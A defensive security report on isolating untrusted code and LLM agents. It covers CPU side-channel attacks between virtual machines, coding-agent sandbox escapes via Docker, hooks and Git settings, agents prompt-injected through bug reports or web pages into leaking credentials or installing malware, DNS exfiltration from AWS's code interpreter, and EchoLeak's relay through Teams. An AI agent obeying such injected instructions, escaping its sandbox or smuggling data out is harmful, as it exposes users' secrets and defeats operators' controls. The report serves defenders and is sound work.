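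One variant of Medusa, an MDS attack, leaked data between virtual machines but not between ordinary processes. Weissman and colleagues think the cause is the way virtual machines translate memory addresses. AWS's setup guide recommended disabling simultaneous multithreading (SMT), which lets one core run two threads at once. Disabling SMT alone stopped only one of the five Medusa combinations that leaked between virtual machines. Having the host overwrite its buffers stopped four, and the last required both measures. The guide didn't mention overwriting buffers, though most Linux distributions do it by default. For RIDL, another family of MDS attacks, SMT accounted for most of the leaks, so a reviewer needs to check both settings.

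Spectre also leaked data between virtual machines with the recommended protections on. One form worked even when the two machines took turns on a single hardware thread, which is how they would share a core with SMT disabled. Another form worked only when they ran at the same time on the same core. A Linux setting should have prevented this second leak, but a kernel bug had probably turned the setting off.

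Weissman and colleagues made the attacks easier by disabling address randomisation in the tests between virtual machines, and used older microcode (the processor's updatable internal instructions). AWS replied that additional measures protected its own services, but agreed that Firecracker doesn't provide this protection by itself and planned to update its guide. The results apply to people who follow the guide to set up Firecracker, but don't show that AWS's Lambda service leaks data.

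#### VMScape

The Firecracker tests suggested that the host's kernel was well protected, because Linux applies Spectre defences whenever control returns to it from a virtual machine. *VMScape* (Graf, Rüegge and colleagues, 2026) found that these defences did not fully protect QEMU, an ordinary program that provides each virtual machine's simulated devices on many Linux hosts. Predictions trained inside the virtual machine could still affect QEMU when it ran after the kernel, so a malicious customer could make QEMU leak its own memory.

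Linux Adictos' *VMScape Spectre-BTI* reports that the VMScape attack, made public in September 2025, affects AMD processors from Zen 1 to Zen 5 and Intel's Coffee Lake, and reads 32 bytes per second. According to OODA Loop's *VMScape*, the researchers extracted a disk encryption key in about 18 minutes. Reading a 256-bit key at that rate takes one second, so nearly all of the 18 minutes must have gone into preparation and finding the key.

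The fix is to flush the branch predictor after the virtual machine stops and before QEMU runs. This typically reduces performance by about 1%, because the processor returns to QEMU much less often than to the kernel. Intel's *VMSCAPE* (2025) states that existing mitigations on its processors can deal with the problem and that its engineers were working with Linux to apply them.

### New attacks in 2026

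In November 2026, Google told customers about three flaws in AMD's Zen 5 server processors, called Turin. The Hacker News' *Google Cloud Warns Three AMD Turin CPU Flaws Could Leak Data* (2026) explains that code inside a virtual machine may be able to infer data from other processes or the kernel in the same virtual machine. AMD had disclosed two of these flaws for older processors in 2025 and had said that they did not affect Zen 5. Any review that relied on that statement now needs to be repeated.

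Google has already blocked attacks from its customers' virtual machines on each other and on the host. To protect processes inside a virtual machine from each other, the customer must install a kernel update and, once Google has updated the processor information it reports, stop and start the machine. Restarting only the operating system is not enough. As of 12 November, Debian had fixed the newest flaw only in its unstable release. AMD advises companies that own their servers to update both the firmware and the operating system, and warns that the protection may reduce performance.

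Researchers disclosed Branch Target Reuse in September. It exploits just-in-time compilers, which translate a program into machine code while it runs and may later put different code at the same address. The branch predictor can still hold a jump from the old code, which sends the processor to the wrong place in the new code. *New Spectre v2 Variant Exposes Intel, AMD, Arm CPUs to Data Leaks* (Kovacs, 2026) lists browsers, language runtimes and the operating-system kernel as targets.

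The attack is much faster than VMScape. TechRadar's *Notorious Spectre CPU vulnerability returns hitting JIT engines via side channel attacks* gives an expected rate of 5.7 kilobytes per second on one recent Intel design, so leaking a gigabyte would take about two days. The researchers used the attack to recover the root account's password hash from a Linux system. Linux developers and Oracle have released mitigations, while Mozilla has chosen to rely more on site isolation in Firefox. Flushing the predictor would probably work too, but it would slow programs down.

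Choosing a less common type of processor doesn't avoid the problem. SC Media's *Spectre vulnerabilities found on commercial RISC-V chips* (2026) describes attacks on processors that use RISC-V, an open instruction set. One attack read Linux kernel memory at 338 bytes per second. Software defences built for other processors cannot be applied directly to RISC-V.

### Why coarse clocks only slow the attack

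After Spectre, most major browsers made their clocks less precise, with steps of 20 microseconds or 1 millisecond, and added random variation. They also disabled memory shared between scripts, because one script could continuously increment a counter there while another read it as a clock.

In the invented example above, a cached read is 80 nanoseconds faster than an uncached one. A clock with 1-millisecond steps is too coarse to measure that difference for a single read, but if the attacker sets up the same read 12,500 times, the difference adds up to 1 millisecond. She needs more measurements when the timings vary randomly, but that variation tends to average out.

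*Dynamic Process Isolation* (2021) demonstrated a timing attack on Cloudflare Workers, which runs different customers' JavaScript in one process and gave scripts no precise local clock. The attack leaked one bit at a time, amplified the timing difference, and measured it with a clock outside the service. Reis and colleagues add that browsers contain too many other sources of time to find them all, and that an attacker can extract the results of speculative execution without timing a cache.

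A less precise clock can still make a long secret impractical to steal. It is a weak defence for a short key, and it does little against a worker that runs native code, because such a worker can usually read the processor's cycle counter. Chrome restored precise clocks and shared memory on the platforms where it had deployed Site Isolation.

### Separating programs on the processor

Disabling SMT prevents an attacker from running on the same core at the same time as the victim. It does not stop attacks in which the two programs take turns on the core, as the Firecracker tests showed. It can also reduce a processor's computing power by up to 30%, in which case a busy cloud service can serve proportionally fewer customers per machine.

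For many workloads, core scheduling reduces performance less than disabling SMT. SMT stays on, but the operating system lets two programs run on the same core simultaneously only if they belong to the same trust group. The slowdown depends on how often a hardware thread sits idle because no program from the same group is ready to run. Like disabling SMT, core scheduling doesn't prevent leaks through data or predictions left behind when programs take turns on a core, or through a larger cache that different cores may share.

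Flushing protects against what a program leaves behind in the predictor only if it happens at every boundary and nothing can retrain the predictor afterwards. VMScape exploited a boundary where Linux did not flush. TONTOU, an attack that two MIT researchers presented in August 2026, exploits the short interval between the flush and the protected code. An unprivileged program sets timers to interrupt the processor very frequently. If an interrupt arrives during that interval, the interrupt handler can put harmful predictions back.

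The interval on AMD processors is only two instructions long, but the researchers hit it. According to Clubic's *Huit ans après Spectre, des chercheurs contournent encore eIBRS et Safe RET*, the attack read kernel memory on a Zen 2 processor at 5.47 bytes per second with about 92% accuracy. It found the file of password hashes in five of ten runs. The complete attack exists only for Zen 2. Digital Trends' *MIT researchers found a new Spectre attack* reports that AMD responded with a kernel patch, while Intel plans no further mitigation because it thinks real attacks would depend on too many conditions.

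A dedicated machine removes other customers from the processor, so they can't exploit its flaws, including ones nobody has discovered yet. It is the most expensive option because the customer pays for idle capacity. Giving each long-lived virtual machine its own cores costs less and separates the buffers and predictors inside those cores, but usually not the larger shared cache. Neither measure separates a company's worker from its billing service if both run on the same dedicated hardware.

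### Choosing by who shares the processor

Hardware leaks matter when untrusted code shares a processor with a secret that it isn't allowed to read. *AI Code Sandboxes* (2026), a comparison of sandboxes for code written by language models, leaves these leaks out of scope. It assumes that a single operator uses the machine, so there are no other customers to steal from. That is reasonable if the sandboxed code can already get everything on the machine, but it would be wrong for a sandbox on a laptop that also runs the user's password manager.

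| Who shares the processor | Secrets on it | Reasonable choice |
|---|---|---|
| Only programs that may read everything on the machine | None from the attacker's point of view | Normal updates |
| Strangers' scripts within one program | Other sites' or customers' data | A separate process for each party, with only that party's data, plus current system updates |
| A worker and a trusted service of the same company | Card details, passwords | Current updates, buffer clearing and predictor flushing, with core scheduling or no SMT |
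| The same worker and service | A long-lived key whose theft would be very costly | Move the service that holds the key to another machine |
| Customers who don't trust one another | Ordinary business data | Separate virtual machines that never use a core at the same time, with flushing at every switch |
| The same customers | Keys that protect many other systems | Dedicated machines |

This choice assumes that the customer trusts the machine's operator. Some AMD processors offer confidential virtual machines, which use encryption and access controls to keep even the operator out. Skyfall, an attack disclosed in November 2026, let a malicious operator recover a disk encryption key from one. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that the researchers changed the victim's kernel to pause while the key was in the processor's registers,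 although they say a real operator could reach that moment another way. AMD lists a microcode fix dated August and planned to give server makers the related firmware in November. Customers who cannot accept this risk need hardware they control.

There is much less evidence of criminal use than of successful demonstrations. As of 12 November 2026, neither AMD nor Google had reported any exploitation of the Turin flaws, and none of them was in the US government's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities. Such attacks may leave no log entries, so the lack of reports is weaker evidence that nobody has used them than it would be for most bugs. But attackers also have easier options. The Hacker News' *Linux KVM Flaw CVE-2026-99312 Lets Guest VMs Access Host Memory* (2026) describes a software bug that let researchers read 127 gigabytes of a cloud host's memory from inside a virtual machine, which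 would take about 126 years at VMScape's rate.

For most systems, it therefore makes sense to fix software bugs and excess permissions before paying for dedicated hardware. A service that holds a valuable key is an exception, because an attacker can steal the key even through a slow leak, and moving that one service to a separate machine may cost little.

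## Local services, files and credentials that trust an agent

Excess permissions are a particular problem with LLM agents because an agent often has the same rights as its user. Coding agents, for example, run command-line tools with their user's permissions, according to NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*. A developer's account may hold keys to other machines, cloud credentials and a browser that is already logged in. OpenSSH's worker, by contrast, has no user's rights before login.

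If an agent follows instructions that an attacker planted in a web page or bug report, the attacker can use the local services, files and credentials that trust the agent. The agent is then a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler. Cloud services and local programs check which account or machine sent a request, and the agent passes that check because its requests do come from the trusted account or machine. A compromised worker process passes a network address check for the same reason.

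### Credentials and cloud roles

An agent may use its credentials for anyone who asks. In an experiment described in *Agents of Chaos* (2026), agents complied with most requests from people who were not their owners, and disclosed 124 email records. They refused only overtly suspicious requests, such as one to transfer their own configuration files.

The risk is greater when an agent's job is to read text from strangers. Software projects use agents to sort incoming bug reports, in automated jobs that may hold the project's credentials. Pillar Security's *My Agentic Trust Issues* describes an attack on the repository of Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent. Instructions hidden in a public bug report made the sorting agent reveal secrets from its job. The attacker could use those secrets to obtain a token with full write access to the repository, and then change software that other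 people install.

Workload Identity Federation lets such jobs run without stored secrets. The job proves its identity to the cloud provider and receives credentials when it runs. Google's *Use Gemini CLI Security Extension for GitHub PR reviews* recommends it because nobody has to replace old keys by hand or keep them out of logs. But federation doesn't stop a prompt-injected agent from using the credentials. Lisichkin's *A WIF Of Fresh Access* (2026) reports another attack that began with a bug report on the same project. The agent's job received a legitimate credentials file through the federation, and the researcher copied it out. Most of the credentials gave few rights, but one led to editor-level access to an internal Google Cloud project. Google has since fixed the flaw.

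The federation had correctly identified the job. As with the session token of Amazon's metadata service, the proof of identity covered everything running in the job, including an agent following a stranger's instructions. The damage depended on the rights attached to the credentials.

### Tool servers and daemons on the same machine

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for programs to offer tools to a language model. Developers often run MCP tool servers on their own machines and test them with MCP Inspector, a program from Anthropic. Inspector has a web page, where the developer enters commands, and a proxy, which starts the tool servers.

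Before version 0.14.1, MCP Inspector's proxy started programs for anyone who could connect to it. GitLab's *CVE-2025-49596* (2025) classifies the flaw as missing authentication for a critical function. According to Tenable (2025), whose researchers reported the flaw, people downloaded Inspector more than 38,000 times a week. The proxy listened on all the machine's network interfaces, so other machines on the network could send it commands. A malicious website could also send it commands through the developer's browser.

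Anthropic changed the proxy to require a session token, listen only on the loopback address, and accept web requests only from Inspector's own local page. An injected agent on the same machine can get past the last two checks, as a captured worker could, so only the token helps against it. Inspector prints the token when it starts, so the developer has to keep that output away from the agent. Developers can also switch the authentication off.

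The same mistake soon appeared in MCPJam inspector, a similar tool from another developer. GitLab's *CVE-2026-23744* (2026), published in January, describes a flaw that let an attacker install a tool server with a single web request. GitLab considers it more severe than the original because the victim does not have to click on anything. A reviewer should therefore check every local tool server, including those that developers start only for testing.

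A local service can also be dangerous when it works as documented. Docker starts containers through a daemon, a background program that takes commands over a local socket. The daemon runs as root and can share any directory on its host with a container. AkitaOnRails' *AI-Jail* (2026), an account of a security update to a sandbox for coding agents, cites Docker's advice that only trusted users should control the daemon. The update blocks access to the daemon by default and warns users who allow it.

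Lisichkin (2026), in *The Week of Sandbox Escapes Day 2*, reports that three coding agents could get around their sandboxes through Docker on Macs when network access was on. Each sandbox kept the agent from writing outside the project folder, but the agent could use Docker to start a container with access to the user's whole home directory. The sandbox restricted the agent's process but not what the Docker daemon did at the agent's request.

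Lisichkin sent the finding to all three makers and got three different answers:

- Cursor, the maker of an AI code editor, fixed it. NVD's *CVE-2026-73218 Detail* (2026) gives the severity as 7.7 out of 10 and lists version 3.0.0 as safe.
- OpenAI, which makes Codex, agreed that it had not intended this behaviour and paid for the report, but classed it as informational. It said that its current permissions deny access to local sockets unless the user allows a particular one.
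- The Gemini CLI team did not consider it a bug, because its documentation describes the risk.

OpenAI's answer is reasonable if the default blocks the socket. But a user who turns on network access to download packages may not expect this to also expose a service with root's powers. The reviewer can check whether the socket is reachable by trying to connect to it from inside the sandbox, with the team's actual settings.

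### Files that other programs run later

The Docker problem was one of seven findings in a Pillar Security study of Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Antigravity, Google's AI code editor. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) summarised the study in July 2026. In almost every case, the agent only had to write something that a trusted program outside the sandbox would later run or load.

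| Type of failure | Findings | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The sandbox allows everything that its rules do not forbid | Antigravity: the rules left some macOS features available that could run programs outside the sandbox | Google downgraded it as hard to exploit |
| Project settings can run commands | Cursor: a Python interpreter in the project, Git settings and hooks; Antigravity: editor tasks | Cursor fixed all three of its flaws; Google downgraded its own |
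| A list of safe commands checks only their names | Codex: a Git command that looked read-only could have other effects | OpenAI fixed it and paid a bounty |
| A privileged daemon runs outside the sandbox | Cursor, Codex and Gemini CLI: Docker | Cursor fixed it; OpenAI called it informational; Google called it documented |

Four of the seven findings involve project settings, which developers have long used to tell their tools how to build and test a program. One such setting is a hook, a command that runs automatically after a certain event. According to the advisory text in Exploit Intel's *Cursor Desktop sandbox escape via Claude hook configuration*, Cursor could run hooks defined in the project folder when the agent finished its turn, without the user's approval. An agent that could write to the folder could leave a command there for Cursor to run with the user's full rights. In another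 case, the agent changed the project's copy of the Python interpreter, and an editor extension ran it while checking which interpreters were available.

Cursor's sandbox protected Git's settings but identified them by their path, and Git can keep them in a folder with a different name. The Codex flaw came from a similar shortcut, which was to treat a Git command as harmless based on its name, even though options can change what the command does.

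Most of the Cursor fixes came in version 3.0. The Hacker News' *Critical Cursor Flaws Could Let Prompt Injection Escape Sandbox and Run Commands* (2026) dates that release to 2 April, more than three months before Pillar published its findings. The release also fixed two other sandbox flaws, found by Cato AI Labs and rated 9.8 out of 10 for severity.

Google accepted both Antigravity reports as valid but considered the flaws hard to exploit because an attacker needs social engineering or a developer who trusts a repository containing the injection. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* reports that Google did not patch either flaw.

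Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) give some support to Google's view in *Takedown*, a study of eight coding agents. They call an attacker who controls the whole project folder relatively strong, since a hostile project can often run code without an agent's help. But they note that a harmless project may contain hostile files, for instance in a third-party module. Developers import such modules all the time, so the need for a trusted repository is a weak reason to leave the flaws open.

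Pillar sells software that records what an agent wrote and which programs outside the sandbox then used it, so it has a commercial interest in showing that sandboxes are not enough. Cursor and OpenAI confirmed and fixed several of the flaws, so this interest is no reason to doubt them. But the study does not measure how likely an attack is to succeed. Lisichkin's Docker demonstrations gave the agent explicit instructions because these were easiest to reproduce, and he expected hidden instructions to work as well.

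Lee and colleagues, who withheld the product names, found 15 security issues. They combined them to run commands of their choice in five of the eight agents and steal data from anywhere on the machine in four, without the user's involvement or approval. They also found that files can carry an attack back into the agent. All eight agents kept rule files, which hold standing instructions for the model, in the project folder, and seven added them to the model's input without telling the user.

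Stronger isolation does not remove the problem if people still copy files out of the sandbox. Imperva's *CopyEscape* describes a flaw in Docker's command for copying files out of a container. A malicious container could make the command write to host locations the user had not chosen. Docker confirmed that the flaw also affected its separate sandbox product, so the reviewer should treat the copying program as part of the boundary.

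### Messages from other agents

Developers sometimes divide a task among several agents, so that one reads documents and another runs commands. This achieves little privilege separation if the second agent carries out every request from the first, even though it never sees a hostile document itself.

Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of LLMs*, tested whether agents built on 18 models would install malware. They asked an agent directly, hid the request in a document that it retrieved, or had one agent read the document and pass the command to another. Seventeen models installed the malware at least once when asked directly, and 15 did so when the request was in the document. All 18 did so when another agent passed on the command, including the three that had resisted the document.

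These results show that every model could fail, but not that they all usually did, because Lupinacci and colleagues counted a model as vulnerable if any of up to 18 attempts succeeded. A model that obeyed one request in ten would fail this test about 85% of the time over 18 independent attempts. They also gave the agents only minimal security instructions, and the second agent's only job was to carry out commands from the first. The test is still relevant to systems built this way, but less so to an agent instructed to question what it receives.

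*Operational Reframing and Approval-Framed Delegation in Multi-Agent LLM Safety* (2026) reports a smaller difference between harmful requests in their original form and a planning agent's versions of them. With the planner's versions, Gemini's compliance rose from 8.9% to 27.8% and Claude's from 17.8% to 25.6%, while GPT's fell from 43.3% to 41.1%, a difference of two answers out of 90. Another model judged the answers, so the exact rates are uncertain. Rewording the requests as operational tasks, without any planner, raised compliance in all four models tested, so part of the danger may come from how an agent phrases a request rather than who sends it.

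An agent's trust in a message can also depend on who appears to have sent it. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a benchmark called TrustFork, which gives an orchestrator, the agent that assigns the work, four subagents to consult. One subagent has a risky goal and the other three are on the user's side. Swapping the model-family labels that the orchestrator saw, without changing the models themselves, nearly tripled how often it obtained the risky answer.

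When another subagent contradicted the risky advice, the orchestrator still acted on it in 72.0% of cases on average. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48.6% of cases with one supporting program and 55.4% with another, while Kimi-K2.6 always did. However, the risky subagent kept its authority after a contradiction in only 760 of the 27,826 valid runs (less than 3%). More often, the orchestrator never obtained the evidence that would have contradicted the subagent.

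A displayed model name, like a network address, is a poor basis for trust because it doesn't prove who sent the message. Even a sender with a verified name may be following injected instructions. Mao and colleagues tried three defences, and hiding the names helped most consistently. Checking before acting helped only when the supporting program passed on enough of the subagents' evidence.

In *The Troy Moment* (2026), however, agents working in live groups typically checked each other's claims before acting on them. *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026) found that models differ sharply in how much they check and how they react when another agent fails. After one unreliable answer, some models began to recheck every agent, which makes the whole system more expensive to run. A team can measure these behaviors before deployment, but should repeat the test when it changes models.

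It makes sense for instructions to agents to limit what they may do, rather than prescribe whom they should ask. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) describes agents that were told to send change requests only to an administrator. They stopped asking resource owners directly, but the owners saw the requests in a shared channel and carried them out anyway. Telling agents to do only their own task worked better. A prompt-injected agent may ignore either instruction, so the tools should enforce the limit.

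### What refusal and approval change

Unlike a compromised worker process, an agent may refuse an attacker's injected instructions. *What Guides the Agent?* (2026) assumes that an agent is "honest but vulnerable", meaning it does not set out to break the user's rules but may mistake outside text for instructions. Refusals lower the number of successful attacks, but they don't reduce the access that the cloud role, the daemon and the project folder grant when the agent obeys.

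Refusal works best when a single request is plainly harmful. Editing a project's settings is ordinary work for a coding agent, and the harm occurs later, when another program runs the result and the model has no chance to refuse. Refusal can also fail when the model recognises the attack. Five of the models Lupinacci and colleagues tested identified the direct request as malicious but still installed the malware.

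User approval has no equivalent in OpenSSH, whose monitor applies fixed rules without asking anyone. A person can notice that a request has nothing to do with the task, which a fixed rule may miss. But NVIDIA warns that people who must approve many actions start approving them without looking. The prompt may also fail to show what matters, and then reading it carefully doesn't help. Docker, which sells sandboxes for agents, describes a flaw in Cursor, CVE-2026-22708, in which the user approved a harmless-looking command and the attacker's code ran as well.

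Approval is therefore most useful for rare actions whose full effect the user can see. NVIDIA recommends asking the user each time an agent tries to do something its isolation would otherwise block, such as opening a network connection, because a single approval could otherwise cover many later actions. It advises against offering approval for changes to the agent's own configuration files, which only the user should edit, by hand.

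### Comparing the remedies

NVIDIA's guidance lists three mandatory controls: restrict network connections, block writes outside the project folder, and block writes to configuration files wherever they are. It recommends enforcing them in the operating system. An agent's own program can inspect a command before it starts but cannot control the programs that the command then launches, whereas limits set by the operating system apply to those programs too.

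| Remedy | What it prevents | What an injected agent can still do | Cost to ordinary work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credentials held outside the sandbox | Copying a secret for later use | Make any request that the holder of the credential allows | Tools that expect to read the key themselves may fail |
| Narrow roles | Using rights that the task doesn't need | Misuse the remaining rights | Someone has to maintain the roles, and unusual tasks fail |
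| Authenticated local services | Commands from programs without the token | Use any token it can read | Developers have to set up and protect tokens |
| Write-protected configuration | Planting commands in protected files | Use a file that nobody thought to protect | The user has to edit settings by hand |
| Helpers under the agent's policy | Gaining extra rights through a file that a helper runs | Do anything the policy allows | Extensions may lose files or connections they need |

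A proxy outside the sandbox could hold a password and add it to the agent's requests, so that the agent never sees it. As with OpenSSH's host key, an attacker could still use the password while she controls the agent. A narrow role limits the harm she can do with it, so it makes sense to use both remedies. For example, an agent that sorts bug reports may need to read and label them, but it does not need to change the project's code.

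Write protection is easy to add and would have stopped the hook attack on Cursor. But it depends on a list of sensitive files, and the Git finding shows how easily such a list can miss one. Running helpers under the agent's policy is stronger because nobody has to know in advance which files can run commands. NVIDIA recommends but does not require doing this for the whole editor, including hooks, tool servers and anything else it starts. This approach is also more disruptive, since an editor may legitimately need files and connections that the agent should not have. A team that cannot accept the disruption can start by applying the policy to helpers that run automatically, because no user is there to notice a problem.

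Even a small restriction can interrupt existing work. After the first Gemini CLI attack, Google stopped the program from automatically trusting project folders when it runs without a user present. VPNCentral's *Critical Gemini CLI Flaw Lets Attackers Target CI Workflows* notes that some automated jobs might stop loading their project settings until teams change their trust settings. That disruption is reasonable for a job that reads bug reports from strangers. Blocking Docker is more disruptive, because an agent that builds and tests containers can no longer do its job on the developer's machine. The agent could instead have its own Docker daemon inside a virtual machine that shares none of the user's folders.

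For the mail assistant described earlier, the mail tool should keep the login outside the sandbox and let the assistant read mail but not send or delete it. The assistant should not be able to start other local services or change its own settings. Files in its working folder can also be dangerous, because the user will open them with ordinary programs. A plain-text summary carries little risk, but a script or a spreadsheet with macros can run commands with the user's rights. The user should open such files inside the sandbox, or the assistant should produce only files in formats that cannot run code.

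## Network paths left open to a restricted agent

An agent that cannot steal a credential or change its own settings may still be able to send out what it has read. Administrators often try to prevent this by turning off the sandbox's network access. That usually stops programs in the sandbox from connecting to outside machines, but other software, such as a name server, a permitted cloud service or the user's browser, may still pass data on for them.

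### How a name lookup carries data out

To look up a host's address in DNS, a program sends the host's name to a resolver, a server that usually belongs to the company or the cloud provider. If the resolver doesn't have the address, it queries the name server responsible for that domain, which the domain's owner can run.

Suppose code in a sandbox asks a DNS resolver for the address of a host called "blue" in a domain that an attacker owns. The resolver passes the full name to the attacker's name server, which logs the word "blue". A firewall that blocks every direct connection to the internet doesn't prevent this, because the code contacts only the resolver. Caching doesn't prevent it either, because each new piece of data produces a new name that the resolver has to look up. Each query carries little data, but a program can send many. The reply returns by the same route and can contain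 instructions from the attacker.

### The AWS Bedrock code interpreter

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is an AWS service for running agents. Its Code Interpreter uses a small virtual machine to run programs that an agent writes, for example to analyse a spreadsheet. Customers choose between public mode, which has full internet access, VPC mode, which connects the interpreter to a private network that the customer configures, and sandbox mode, which AWS originally advertised as "complete isolation with no external access".

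The security company BeyondTrust (March 2026) reported that sandbox mode still let DNS queries out. In the first test, a connection to the researchers' server seemed to fail, but the DNS query had already reached them. A reviewer who looked only at the error message would have concluded that the isolation worked. The researchers then built a two-way channel over DNS and used it to run commands inside the sandbox. An attacker would first have to get code into the interpreter, which BeyondTrust did with a data file whose instructions influenced the program the agent wrote.

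The interpreter's cloud role determined what such code could steal. The default role in AWS's starter toolkit could read every storage bucket in the customer's account and had full access to the account's DynamoDB databases and stored secrets. Customers could also easily give the interpreter a role meant for another part of AgentCore, because the same trust setting covers all of these roles. Unit 42, the research group of Palo Alto Networks, told AWS about the same DNS path in November 2025. It warned that customers often attach powerful roles to these interpreters because they trust the sandbox.

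AWS reproduced BeyondTrust's finding in September 2025 and deployed a fix on 1 November, but soon rolled it back. In December it decided not to fix the problem. It said publicly that the service was operating as expected, because code in sandbox mode needs DNS to reach S3, Amazon's storage service. It changed the documentation to read "limited external network access" and recommended VPC mode for complete isolation.

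The sandbox had to look up Amazon's domain names to reach S3, but that doesn't explain why it looked up other domains too. AWS later closed the path. BeyondTrust's timeline dates the fix to 15 April 2026, a month after publication, although other parts of the same page still list no fix. In May, AWS's *Resource management* described sandbox mode as having limited access to AWS services and named only S3.

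Gebala (2026), in *AWS Bedrock AgentCore*, tested all three modes on 26 April. In sandbox mode, AWS names still resolved but outside names did not, and of the AWS services he tried, only S3 accepted connections. In VPC mode, outside names resolved even though his private network had no route to the internet, because AWS's default resolver looked them up for the interpreter. A customer who moved to VPC mode without filtering DNS therefore had the kind of leak that AWS had just closed in sandbox mode. When Gebala added a DNS firewall that allowed only Amazon's names, the outside lookups failed.

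One person ran this test in one region, and he did not set up a name server to receive data. The result is still convincing, because a resolver that answers for arbitrary outside names will normally forward a query for a name it has not seen before.

AWS's automated compliance check *bedrockagentcore-codeinterpreter-networkmode-check* marks interpreters in public or sandbox mode as non-compliant, but it checks only the mode, so an interpreter in VPC mode passes even without a DNS firewall. A better test is to look up a new name from inside the sandbox, under a domain whose name server the reviewer controls, and then check that server's log for the query.

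### Permitted services as relays

Even with DNS closed, data can leave through a service on the allowlist. Many customers share services such as S3, so a rule that permits the service's address may also permit uploads to an attacker's account.

Gebala notes that code in sandbox mode might copy data to an attacker's bucket if the interpreter's role allows it, although he did not test this. He recommends narrowing the role, but that may not be enough because some upload addresses carry their own permission. In the interpreter's metadata, Unit 42 found one that AWS uses to store logs in its own account. An attacker could in principle supply such an address for her own bucket, making the role's permissions irrelevant. To prevent this, the network rule has to check who owns the bucket.

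A permitted service can also fetch an outside address on request, as it did in EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot. Copilot answers questions using the mail, files and chats that its user can read. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, describes how a single email could make it leak them:

1. The attacker sends an email whose instructions seem to address a human reader, and Microsoft's filter for prompt injection lets it through.
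2. The user later asks Copilot a question, and Copilot retrieves the email along with internal documents.
3. Copilot follows the instructions and writes an answer containing an image, with sensitive data in the image's address.
4. The user's browser loads the image automatically and so sends the data out.

The attack got past two more defences. Copilot removed outside links from its answers, but it missed links written in an alternative format. The web page's content security policy limited the sites from which the browser could load images. The attacker's server was not on the allowed list, but a Microsoft Teams service was, and it would fetch any address given in a request. The browser contacted this service, which passed the data to the attacker's server.

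The browser enforced its policy correctly, and Copilot itself never connected to the attacker. A reviewer would have needed to examine what the browser loads and what each permitted service does with a request.

Aim Labs, which discovered the flaw, had first found a route through SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing service. The policy permitted every customer's SharePoint site, including one that an attacker could set up. That route worked only if the user accepted an invitation to the attacker's site, while the Teams route needed no action from the user.

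*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reports that Microsoft fixed the flaw on its servers in May 2025, before it became public, and that there was no evidence of real attacks. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier Copilot attack that hid mailbox data in a link. The user had to click that link, but in EchoLeak automatic loading removed this step. Microsoft fixed the earlier flaw in July 2024.

The customer may not be able to see such a request. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when it had access to a Gmail account. The provider's servers sent the data out, so the request could be missing from the logs of the user's browser and the customer's computers.

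### Counting requests instead of reading answers

In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) tested prompt injection by counting the requests that reached a simulated attacker's server, whereas other tests often judge an agent by the text it writes. Their agent used qwen2.5:7b, a small open model, and had sensitive data such as an API key in its input. The user always asked for a summary of a web page. The page contained instructions to send the data in a web request, supposedly to verify the agent's connection.

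Lan and colleagues put the instructions in the page's title, description, body or link text. They delivered the page directly or through redirects and asked for the data whole or in four pieces. They ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times.

Requests reached the attacker's server in 423 of the 480 runs (88.1%), compared with none of the 120 runs with harmless pages. In 95% of the successful attacks, the agent's answer looked harmless, so someone checking only the answers would have missed them.

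Splitting the data made the attack less reliable. Requests arrived in 185 of 240 runs, compared with 238 of 240 when the agent sent the data whole, and the 185 may include runs in which some pieces never arrived. Splitting also made the leak harder to recognise, reducing the measured chance of finding sensitive data in the first request from 96.7% to 26.3%. But the paper reports a lower figure, 15.8%, for the first three requests, which is impossible under its own definition because those three include the first. The experiment shows that an agent can split a secret, but how much this helps an attacker is uncertain.

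They also tested several defences, with 30 runs each, against an attack that always succeeded without a defence. A warning in the agent's standing instructions reduced the attack's success rate to 66.7%. Marking the page's text as untrusted, which Reddy and Gujral suggest as a defence against EchoLeak, made no difference. An allowlist blocked every request, as expected, since the attacker's domain was not on it.

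Other filters also stopped every leak, but the evidence for them is weaker. One blocked addresses containing words such as "collect", which appeared in the test attack's address. Two others looked for text that resembled a secret, and the agent tried to send data in only 23.3% of runs with one and 0% with the other. Such a filter acts after the model has written its request, so it should not have reduced the number of attempts. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model avoided suspicious text when this monitoring was active, but they don't explain how it could have known.

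The conditions favoured the attacker, because the secret was directly in the model's input and the agent had almost no security instructions. The study also covered only web requests, not DNS.

### Why reworded attacks defeat some defences

In *The Framing Gap*, Rahman and Kim (2026) gave an agent an invented secret that it was allowed to send to only one trusted host. The agent read a web page and chose a single action, which the test recorded but did not carry out. An attack counted as successful only if the agent leaked the secret after reading the hostile page but not after reading a clean one.

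GPT-4o did not leak the secret in any of 200 trials of ten openly worded attacks. Rahman and Kim then rewrote the page so that the secret seemed to be a signature or setting that the request required, or so that the attacker's host had a trustworthy-looking name. GPT-4o leaked the secret in 40% of 160 trials of these attacks, including every trial of two of the eight wordings. Success rates rose sharply on five of the six models, but on Mistral 7B they rose only from 26.0% to 27.5%.

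Each wording had only 10 to 20 trials per model, and identical runs could differ by about 13 percentage points. The models also date from 2024 or earlier, so these rates should not be used to estimate the risk of a current product. In ChatGPT itself, none of 48 valid trials succeeded, which is consistent with a true success rate of up to 7.4%. Rahman and Kim could not tell which of ChatGPT's protections was responsible, and they did not test ChatGPT with access to a mailbox or other private source.

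Several defences failed against the reworded attacks:

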